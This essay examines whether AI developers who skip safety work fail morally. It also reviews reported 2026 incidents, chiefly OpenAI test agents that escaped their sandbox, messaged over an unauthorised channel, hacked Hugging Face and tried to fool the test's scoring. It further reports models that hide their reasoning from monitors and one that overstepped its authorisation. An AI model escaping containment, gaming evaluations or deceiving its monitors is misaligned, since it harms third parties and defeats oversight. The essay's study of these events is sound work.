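# Is Skipping Safety Work a Moral Failing? The Responsibility of AI Developers for the Harms of Their Technology

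## What does it mean to call skipped safety work a moral failing?

AI developers are companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Their moral responsibility, and that of the researchers, managers and executives who work for them, concerns what they owe to the people their systems may harm. Before and after releasing a system, a developer can do safety work, which includes testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and research meant to find or reduce the harm the system could do. This work takes money and time, and for a company with competitors the lost time hurts more. Critics accuse developers of skipping some safety work to release sooner, and many of them call that a moral failing. Defenders answer that the missing work would have achieved little, or that delay also does harm.

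Most of the harm at issue is downstream harm, which happens after research or release, often through the actions of other people or the system itself. For example, a fraudster might use an AI model to clone a young man's voice and phone his grandmother for money, and the researcher who trained the model would never have heard of the fraudster or the family.

The question matters in late 2026 because developers say their systems could cause grave harm, yet they keep building them. In July more than 1,000 people, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun human understanding and control. The journalist Derek Thompson complains in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that most of them then went back to work on more powerful systems. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment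 science at Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" People who write such things can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw the danger.

### Safety work, and four ways of skipping it

Capability tests usually come early. Testers give a new model tasks such as breaking into a computer network or fixing a failed laboratory procedure with a dangerous virus, to learn what it could do in the wrong hands. In misuse tests, they play the malicious user and try to persuade the model to do things it normally refuses to do. The developer then builds safeguards based on the results, such as further training that makes the model decline certain requests, or a filter that reads each exchange and blocks some of them. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model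 without the filter. They also have to keep the model itself from escaping, a risk that became harder to dismiss as science fiction when, according to Thompson, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face.

Monitoring continues after release because a system that passed its tests can still fail in use. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. Its makers first reported 97% accuracy against official US figures, but in later flu seasons it predicted more than double the official figures. Dent wants researchers to ask, before release, how they will measure accuracy afterwards, how a user acting in good faith might go wrong, and how many people an error would hurt and how badly.

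Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, and to detect when they don't. Of these activities, it is the least like product testing. No one can say when it is finished, so it is hard to say when a developer has skipped it.

Skipping safety work means omitting, shortening or overruling safety work that was feasible and that the developer had reason to do. A developer doesn't skip a test that nobody has invented yet, or one that it had good grounds to think pointless. Work that can't be finished before the launch date can still be feasible, because the developer chooses that date and could, for example, allow six weeks for a test instead of two.

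There are four ways of doing it, and they leave different traces.

1. The developer never planned the work. It releases an assistant that can read customers' email, and at no point did anyone propose testing what happens when an email contains hostile instructions. There may be no decision to point to and no document to find.
2. The developer started the work and cut it short. The testers had a plan for eight weeks and got one. From outside this can look like a completed test.
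3. The testers finished and somebody overruled them. They reported a serious problem, and a person with the authority to delay the release went ahead without a fix.
4. The developer did the work but did not disclose the result. Users, outside researchers and governments go on relying on a system whose known faults they can't see.

It may seem odd to count the last of these as skipping, since somebody did the tests. The reason for counting it is that telling people about a danger is often what lets them avoid it. Dent argues that buyers of AI systems usually can't assess the models for themselves, and that this puts the burden of candour on the people who can. A developer that hides a finding has left out the step that would have protected the buyer. (Some secrecy is different: publishing a working method of attack before there is a defence could itself be careless.)

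### Two directions of responsibility

People can be responsible for what has already happened or for what happens next. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something happens or is prevented. A babysitter is responsible in this sense for keeping a toddler away from the stove, and the head of security at an AI company is responsible for keeping thieves away from the model's weights. The head of security can delegate the job of guarding the servers, but she still has to check that someone does it.

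Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable, and possibly to blame, for something that has happened. The book chapter *Defining retrospective responsibility* gives the example of a mother who walks into a room, sees spilt milk and holds her child responsible for it. Similarly, if a chatbot helps a stalker find his victim's new address, people will ask who at the company should answer for that.

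Answering for something is less than being guilty of it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame*, responsibility in this sense only means that one can expect the person to respond for the act; fault is a further matter. Causing harm is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, and he may be entirely blameless. (Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for theories that justify praise and blame by their good effects on future behaviour, which is a separate idea with the same label.)

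The two directions are connected, because neglecting a duty is one of the most common reasons people have to answer for something later. But a person can neglect a duty without causing harm, as when a babysitter falls asleep and the toddler happens to stay in bed. Much skipped safety work must be like this. A developer drops a test, and the model turns out to be harmless in the respect the test would have checked. If skipping the test was wrong, it was already wrong when the developer skipped it, given what they knew then.

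### Recklessness, negligence and complicity

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of harming others. Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person in the same role would have guarded against. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), illustrates both, using definitions from Joel Feinberg. In her example, someone burns the brush off a field in a dry summer, and the fire spreads to the neighbours. Their loss is the same in either case, but he was negligent if he never thought about controlling the fire and reckless if he saw the danger, decided not to care and lit it anyway.

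An executive at an AI company is reckless if testers tell her that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent and she releases it unchanged to keep a launch date. A team is negligent if it sells a chatbot to schools and never thinks to test how it answers a pupil who mentions suicide.

Recklessness requires knowingly taking a risk that is unjustified. Douglas's example is speeding on city streets, which may be justified when the driver is taking a badly injured passenger to the hospital but isn't when the driver does it for fun. So an executive who says "we knew the risk and took it" hasn't yet admitted to recklessness, because she may think the risk was justified, as it may be for the driver going to the hospital. Since senior people at several leading developers already admit the danger, much of the argument about them is over whether they have a comparable justification.

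The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state criminal laws, has a similar pair of concepts. A person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly, and one who should be aware of such a risk but is not acts negligently. In both cases the Code requires a gross departure from proper conduct. Conduct that falls well short of this threshold for punishment can still deserve criticism.

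Complicity is sharing in the blame for a wrong by contributing to what others do. In the précis *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish it from two other cases. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a full partner in it. Someone who merely pardons a past wrong is less than complicit, because they contributed nothing to it. A man who lends his car to a friend, knowing that the friend means to rob a shop, is complicit. So is an engineer who prepares the servers for a release that she knows to be reckless. Complicity comes in degrees, which Lepora and Goodin judge by factors including how close the contribution was to the wrong and how easily one could reverse it.

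It is harder to say when silence is complicity. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) starts from cases where many people in a company knew of negligent or criminal activity and said nothing, and it treats some such silence as complicity. Lepora and Goodin allow that some wilful overlooking may fall short of complicity because it has no causal effect. The two positions are compatible if we judge each silent employee by whether speaking up could have changed anything. At a company where a safety objection can stop a launch, speaking up often could change the outcome.

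Even real complicity doesn't settle what a person should have done. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. A safety researcher who stays at a company she distrusts, because her tests catch problems nobody else would, could defend her choice this way.

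### Wrong act, blame, bad character

Calling something a "moral failing" can mean that an act was wrong, that a person is to blame for it, or that the person has a bad character. People often confuse these claims, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

A developer is about to release an assistant that can pay its customers' bills. The plan allows four weeks to test whether criminals could hijack the assistant with instructions hidden in a web page. A rival announces a similar product, and the executive in charge brings the launch forward by three weeks. In the one week left, the testers find that the hijack works about one time in twenty. They send a memo to the executive, who reads it and decides to release now and repair later. The release manager knows that the tests were short and that a memo exists, but he doesn't ask what is in it. He tells a junior engineer to remove the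 step where customers confirm each payment, because it makes the product feel slow. She asks whether the safety team has approved this. He says yes, and she removes the step. Within two months, thieves have emptied several thousand accounts.

Suppose the release was wrong because the danger was obvious, three more weeks would have removed it, and the customers lost far more than they could have gained. That is a judgment about the act, and it remains true whatever we think of the three people.

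The engineer's change let the payments through, so she is causally closest to the theft, but she is probably the least to blame. The classic excuses are force and ignorance, and she has a decent claim to ignorance because she asked the right question and got a false answer. Her orders excuse her much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), pressure reduces blame only to the extent that it takes away a person's freedom, and an instruction from a manager doesn't usually take away much. If she had read the memo and obeyed anyway, she would have been complicit.

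Even if the manager didn't know about the danger, he was at least negligent, because it was his job to know. His false assurance to the engineer was a separate wrong. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. So if the manager left the memo unread because he thought it very likely reported a dangerous flaw, it would be misleading for him to say he didn't know. The executive did know, so she was reckless if the risk was unjustified.

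We can't yet judge their character from this. The executive may have postponed two earlier launches on the testers' advice, even though the delays hurt her, and misjudged this one after a bad month. She is still to blame for it, but calling her callous would go beyond the evidence. The manager may have spent years making sure he never received a safety memo. If so, his character may be much worse than hers, even if he is less to blame for this release.

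Most philosophers would accept that a person can act wrongly without being blameworthy, because otherwise there could be no excuses. They disagree more about whether blaming someone also means judging her character. Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), holds that blame attributes moral unreliability to a person and explains it by something lasting in her character or dispositions. If so, blaming the executive implies something about what she is like, but perhaps only that she gives way under deadlines, not that she is a bad person.

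The problem of many hands makes fault harder to assign in a large company than in the case above. Hundreds of people work on a real release, and each may know and contribute only a little, so nobody seems to have done enough to be at fault for the result.

### The main positions

On the strictest view, a developer may not expose other people to a risk of serious harm until it has done the safety work, even if that means delaying a release to run the tests. Someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous could accept even this duty and deny only that a particular test was worth running.

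Others accept a duty but weigh it against the harm delay would cause. Dent, who does not defend careless work, credits advanced technology with better cancer diagnosis and safer cars, and people lose out when they wait longer for such things. Two arguments about rivals also affect this weighing, and they are easy to confuse. Race pressure is the incentive to cut precaution because a rival may finish first. Replaceability is the claim that if one person or company refuses to do something, another will do it instead. A developer can feel race pressure without believing the replaceability claim, for instance when it fears losing customers to a competitor with a safer product.

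Another view is that responsibility lies with users and governments. Douglas, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause?* (2014), sums up what some scientists have said as "I just develop the technology." Dent's account of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 shows both the appeal of this view and what it leaves out. The driver had used the car's computer-assisted mode in conditions that Tesla had expressly not designed it for. One US agency found no safety defect in the software, which implied that the driver was responsible. A second agency found that the automatic controls had played a major role, and objected that the car had let him use them in those conditions. The agencies could both be right, since a driver can be careless in a badly designed car. Showing that the user was at fault therefore doesn't clear the developer unless there is also a reason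 to think that the user's fault cancels the designer's.

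## Have AI developers in fact cut safety work to ship sooner?

Critics who say a developer cut safety work to ship sooner have to show that the developer left feasible safety work undone and that the launch schedule was the reason. The reason is much harder to show because companies rarely write down that they dropped a test to beat a rival. The evidence about motive therefore comes mainly from employees, and most of those who have talked worked at OpenAI.

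### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, before anyone built one. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which, as Lawfare pointed out, was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. (The exact promise was 20% of what OpenAI had secured by that date, spread over four years.)

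Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". He complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune magazine then reported that the team never got the 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it would do it.

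Alignment research has no clear end point, but outsiders can check a promise that includes a number. The promise also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the work was pointless, because the company had decided that it deserved a fifth of its computers. OpenAI's best defence is that the promise covered four years and more than three remained, so it could have been behind and still have caught up. That defence is weaker because the team no longer exists, even though OpenAI said that other groups would carry on the research. On balance, OpenAI appears to have started safety work and cut it short.

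The evidence that products were the reason comes largely from Leike, who was well placed to know because he was one of the people asking for the computers. But Sutskever had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days, so the team under Sutskever may have lost influence because of that conflict rather than any launch.

The directors who removed Altman also had a safety complaint. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 article in The Atlantic, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The directors had found that Altman was not forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviews releases. Bypassing a review is close to overruling it, and in one respect worse, because the reviewers never get the chance to object, though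 it still matters a good deal what they would have found.

### Short tests and late reports

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, the month Leike left. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, from interviews with employees, that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

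If the employees are right, this is the clearest example of tests cut short for a launch, because they name the launch date as the cause. But the length of a testing period is only a rough measure of how much testing was done. Ten people working late for a week might finish a list of tests that five people would have spread over three weeks. They would probably have less chance to investigate strange results, though, and that work is easy to drop because it isn't on the list.

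The complaints in 2025 were more about late or missing reports. Developers usually release a new model with a report, called a system card or model card, that describes what the model can do, how they tested it and what problems they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model and regarded the first release as experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that it was not one of the most capable, or "frontier", models.

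When a report is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the company did the tests and kept the results to itself or never did them, so a business deciding whether to build on the model has to guess. Still, publishing a good test three weeks late is a much smaller fault than ignoring a bad result, and neither episode shows that Google or OpenAI ignored one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious accident on record happened before release, during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in test environments that should have had no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other people, where they ran their own code on 41 servers.

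OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the organisations found that 1,200 agents had sent about 70,000 messages over a channel OpenAI had never authorised, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main purpose was apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

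The dates matter most for judging whether safety work was skipped. They come from Forlini, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the unauthorised channel, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test didn't need to stop.
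- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an investigation. It closed the gaps it knew about and the tests resumed. The leaders of this response did not know how significant the channel was.
- From 8 to 13 July, the agents prepared and carried out the attack.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
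- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also blames how it trained the models. When its researchers reviewed the records of one training run with better monitoring tools, they found that the agents had probed beyond their limits more and more as training went on, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

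The test was itself safety work, which OpenAI ran to find out what safeguards the models would need, so it's a little odd to say that OpenAI skipped safety work here. It also had no launch to hurry for, at least not directly, since it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But its monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it states in its technical report that the guardrails on those products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

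There are decent reasons to loosen some safeguards when testing how well a model can hack. A model that refuses to attack anything will score zero, and its makers won't learn what it could do for a criminal. An alarm built for ordinary customers might also go off constantly when agents are assigned to hack. But a monitor that only checks whether agents have left the test environment wouldn't affect the score. OpenAI had much of the necessary technology and was using it elsewhere. So at least some of this monitoring was feasible, and probably nobody had properly planned it for the research side of the company.

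The decision of 27 June was a different kind of mistake, because somebody received a warning and let the test run. The staff on call seem to have misjudged the alarm. Nothing published suggests that they saw the danger and accepted it, even though letting the test run looks like overruling a tester. If they were at fault, negligence describes it better than recklessness.

METR and Redwood studied only the events of 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to look at. The public knows of the earlier warnings, in May and June, through OpenAI's own account. Companies don't usually invent evidence against themselves, so these dates are believable, but OpenAI may have missed or left out other warnings. Forlini noticed that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and it did not answer when she asked about this.

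Other developers had similar accidents. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April, because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. These tests were planned and carried out, though with a mistake, so they aren't an example of skipped safety work. The time between April and the disclosure at the end of July is harder to explain. If Anthropic didn't know about the earliest break-ins for most of that time, its monitoring was probably inadequate too.

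### Robinson's complaint about culture

None of this ties the accidents to a hurry to release products, but David Robinson does. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he called accidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

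In Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He traces this practice to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". It works tolerably well when failures are small. If a chatbot is rude to customers, the company can apologise and retrain it. But Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that hold a hospital's computers for ransom, when a fix would come too late for some patients.

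He wants developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI had too few such layers in June, when much depended on the judgment of whoever was on call. The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions a more recent example of his, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

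Robinson doesn't accuse his colleagues of bad faith. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he writes that they "try to make good choices", but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He is describing a company-wide failure to plan safety work. Such omissions leave few traces, since there is no cancelled test or memo, so the testimony of someone who sat through 12 launches is about as good as the evidence gets. It is still one person's judgment of how much care was enough, and people who agreed on every fact could disagree with that judgment.

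OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better while they run. It also said that it holds models back when it needs to slow down. Some former staff see the company's speed differently. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by one of them, praises how quickly the company changed direction, arguing that it is better to act on new information than to stick to a plan. This could be the same habit that Robinson describes, since a company that can rush out a product can also stop a training run within days.

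### Pauses and a cancelled release

After the July 2026 attack, OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. *Path to Astra*, a post the company published in September, describes a two-week pause in training models for release and a hold on its biggest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI also delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in early September, AFP reported.

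By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about rogue activity by its agents, according to the Argentine news site Formosa Deportiva. In late September it paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past the limits on its internet access. Constantin writes that around the same time OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

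The cancelled release is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour. The testers found a serious problem, and the people with authority over the launch called it off. Cancelling was probably expensive, too. The Irish Times had reported in September that OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public within a year, and a company in that position would want a new flagship product to show investors. The decision counts against the claim that OpenAI always puts its launch dates first.

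The pauses are weaker evidence because they came after accidents. OpenAI may have been learning from its mistakes, but it may also have been reacting to the Alabama attorney general's office, which subpoenaed it in August as part of an investigation into the attack. Pausing after something has gone wrong is also consistent with Robinson's complaint that the company waits for problems to appear.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It did so although in February it had dropped its general pledge to pause. Halting the tests doesn't count as skipping safety work if the models have been breaking into other people's computers during them, because the developer then has a good reason to stop until it can run them safely,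 even though it knows less about its models without them.

### The models that stayed inside

By November the worry had shifted to unreleased models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be safely released. They also said that the models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some sources think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

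Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and they fear the executives will choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

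Fears about what executives will do are poor evidence of what they have already done. According to Mills, the companies had so far not released these models, which counts somewhat in their favour. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was also unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, a developer can cut safety work without shipping anything, for example by running agents on its own network before arranging to monitor them, and people who look only at what happens before a launch will miss this.

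Mills's report also raises a problem for the word "skipping". Her sources say that researchers have no technical way to control the most advanced models. If that is true, developers have no working safeguard to skip, and the sources' strongest objection is to training and using such models at all. A company could complete every test on its list and still face that objection.

### How far to trust the witnesses

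People who resign and then write about it are not a random sample of employees, since contented staff have little reason to publish an essay. Departures alone are also weak evidence of what work went undone. Fortune (2024) named eight people, including a co-founder, who had left OpenAI around the same time as Sutskever and Leike, but the list doesn't show which tests the company dropped. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he gave no specific reason for leaving, so his letter can't support a case against Anthropic.

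Some evidence suggests that people who stay think much the same. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, one of his colleagues wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." But the people in that chat were also self-selected.

Money is the other common reason for suspicion. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, collected sour replies to Robinson's essay. One reader proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That seems reasonable. But wealth mostly explains why a person feels free to speak now, and it doesn't show whether what they say is false. Money has also kept people quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already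 earned. This became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox. While OpenAI required the promise, the public probably heard fewer complaints than there were.

Secrecy has a similar effect. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, rightly objected that the kind of information matters a great deal. Copying technical secrets is different from showing somebody a worrying test result. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can judge whether OpenAI was protecting its security or hiding a problem.

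The companies' own reports have a different bias. A developer chooses what to investigate and publish, and one that publishes a long account of its accident will look worse than one that publishes nothing. Meta is mentioned in this record mostly in passing, in discussions of other companies' accidents. This may be because Meta is more careful than OpenAI or because fewer people have investigated it.

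An accident doesn't prove that anyone skipped a precaution. Some of the flaws that the agents used against Hugging Face were unknown until the agents found them, so even a careful company could have missed them. It is harder to excuse OpenAI's staff for letting the test continue after they received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked.

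## Are researchers responsible for harms they did not intend?

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Similarly, the people who build a system don't intend most of the harm it causes downstream. Many scientists have held that they aren't responsible for such harm, because their job is to find things out and whoever applies the knowledge is responsible for the results.

### Is science neutral?

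*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what to study without judging how people are likely to use the results. It attributes this view to the Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin and to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project that built the atomic bomb, and quotes both men. Guillemin objected when *Time* magazine ran a story about cruise missiles in its science section. He said that missiles were technology, and that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Oppenheimer said that scientists who come across something "technically sweet" build it first and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

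This is easy to confuse with the demand that governments leave scientists alone, but someone can oppose all censorship of research and still think a particular scientist was wrong to publish the recipe for a virus.

Not every physicist accepted the view. In 1945 James Franck said scientists could no longer disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, according to *The past and future of RRI*, an article on responsible innovation. But the view survives. *Uncertainties and uncertain risks of emerging biotechnology applications* quotes a workshop participant who found it sobering that some biotechnologists didn't see thinking about such risks as their job. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf report that programmers on an open-source project for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) told interviewers that their software was merely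 a tool and that the ethics of using it were up to the user.

One reason for the view is the value of free inquiry. Marie Curie pointed out that when radium was discovered, nobody knew it would be useful in hospitals. If she had needed to name a use first, she might never have looked for it. Knowledge may also be worth having for its own sake, but neither point shows that it outweighs everything else. Heather Douglas notes that we don't let scientists test chemicals on children, even though that might be the best way to learn what the chemicals do. Thomas Douglas adds that if knowledge always came first, governments should fund schools and hospitals only as far as they help science.

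Another argument against holding scientists responsible is that they can't predict how people will use their work. They don't know what they will find, and they know even less about who will read it. This is a fair point about much basic science, but it is less convincing when there is a clear route from the research to a weapon and a known group that wants one. Thomas Douglas compares this with a government deciding whether to let arms manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Civil wars are very unpredictable, but we'd still expect the government to consider what the rebels might do with the weapons. Uncertainty is an even weaker excuse for AI developers, because a developer that tests whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent has already predicted that kind of misuse.

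The best reason for scientists to leave misuse to others is the division of moral labour. A defence lawyer works for her client and leaves the prosecutor and the judge to ensure a just outcome. A shopkeeper who cuts his prices may ruin the shop across the road, and many people think he needn't worry about that as long as the government regulates the market well. Perhaps scientists could concentrate on discovery while an expert agency thinks about misuse. The agency would know more about security than most scientists do, and it could assess a whole type of research at once instead of every laboratory repeating the work.

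### Who else could carry the burden?

Heather Douglas's argument is mainly about whether scientists can hand over their responsibilities in this way. It has four steps.

1. Everyone has a general duty not to be reckless or negligent. The duty covers the side effects of what we do as well as the effects we intend.
2. Taking on a role usually adds duties, as when someone becomes a parent. A role can release a person from a general duty only if somebody else carries the burden instead.
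3. Nobody else could fully take over the duty to think about the harm that research might do, unless they had a say in every decision that scientists make along the way.
4. Such a system would destroy scientists' autonomy. So if scientists want to keep directing their own work, they have to carry the duty themselves.

Almost everyone accepts the first step for drivers, and Douglas thinks scientists have the same kind of duties, though they can do more harm and work on less familiar ground. It is harder to say how much foresight to expect. Douglas thinks this may be easier to judge for scientists than for the average citizen, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work, especially when arguing that it matters. If a researcher wrote in a funding application that her model would speed up the search for new drugs, she can't plausibly claim later that she couldn't have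 imagined its effects.

The lawyer illustrates the second step. She needn't report a past crime her client has confessed, but only because the legal system assigns other people to uncover it. Scientists would need a similar arrangement, and Thomas Douglas doubts that they have one. In 2014 he found that the committees that review experiments mostly looked at how researchers treated their human subjects, and that most funders ignored the risk of misuse. Scientists can't rely on committees or funders to prevent misuse if those bodies don't consider it.

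Even a good agency would miss some dangers. Thomas Douglas therefore compares two systems. In one, scientists never think about misuse. In the other, they leave most of that thinking to the agency but make at least a quick check of their own when there is a clear and severe danger. The second system takes scientists very little time and might prevent a disaster, so it is hard to see how the first could be better. This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, and it still lets scientists leave misuse to the agency in most research.

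 It gives little comfort to leading AI developers, though, because they say themselves that their systems could be severely dangerous.

For the third step, Heather Douglas uses the example of the first plutonium bomb test. Some of the physicists worried beforehand that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that this was impossible. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. Researchers also make many important choices in the details of their methods that never appear in the published paper. In AI, one such choice is what behaviour to reward in training. OpenAI's own researchers needed better monitoring tools to discover that they had sometimes rewarded agents for probing beyond their limits, so an outside committee would have had little chance of noticing.

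This shows only that scientists have to keep part of the duty. Douglas accepts that they can share some of it, as they already do with ethics committees. Her appeal to autonomy also works better for a university physicist than for an employee of an AI company, who has given up much of her autonomy. The employee's managers decide what she builds and when the company releases it, so perhaps they should share the duty. But they can do that only if they understand the risk, and often they won't unless she explains it. So she keeps at least a duty to notice and report dangers.

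Douglas asks less of scientists than some of them fear. She thinks the vast majority of research should continue and that forbidding any of it is very hard to justify. She mostly wants scientists to think about what could go wrong and take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if this slows their work.

### When should a researcher stop?

Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, argues that scientists sometimes have a duty of restraint, a duty not to pursue or publish dangerous research at all. His main example is smallpox. A vaccination campaign had wiped out the disease in nature by 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples. Some scientists wanted to preserve these for research, so the two governments put off destroying them. The Soviet Union went on to mass-produce the virus as a weapon, and some of it apparently left the official store.

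The two countries came close to destroying their samples in 1999, but scientists objected again. American researchers then gave monkeys enormous doses of the virus until a few developed something like the human disease, which could make it possible to test treatments. Koepsell finds this justification circular, since the research was supposed to protect people from smallpox, which threatened them only because someone had kept it.

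Medical researchers must already respect the dignity and welfare of the people they experiment on. Koepsell would extend this protection to humanity as a whole, since an experiment that involves no volunteers can still endanger everyone. His extreme example is ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. He thinks scientists may theorise about such a substance but should go no further.

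He also offers a rough calculation. *R* is the risk posed by the research, *L* is the likelihood that someone else will independently discover and use the dangerous thing, and *P* is the potential benefit of investigating it now, such as a vaccine. The research is justified only if

L + P > R.

Koepsell sets *L* at 99, *P* at 0 and *R* at 100 for ice-nine, and at 70, 10 and 90 for smallpox research today. Both fail the test, but ice-nine fails by only one point. If investigating ice-nine had a benefit of 2, the formula would permit research that could end all life on Earth. The formula also counts *L* in favour of the research even when *P* is zero, although discovering a weapon first does no good if it brings no defence.

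Koepsell calls the calculation crude, and his better argument doesn't depend on it. He describes an "eventual" fallacy, which is to justify research by saying that someone will do it eventually. Given enough time, somebody will discover almost anything, so this would justify all research, however deadly. He also notes that people who reason this way assume they can contain what they discover. OpenAI assumed something similar when it tested how well its agents could hack.

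### The means to harm

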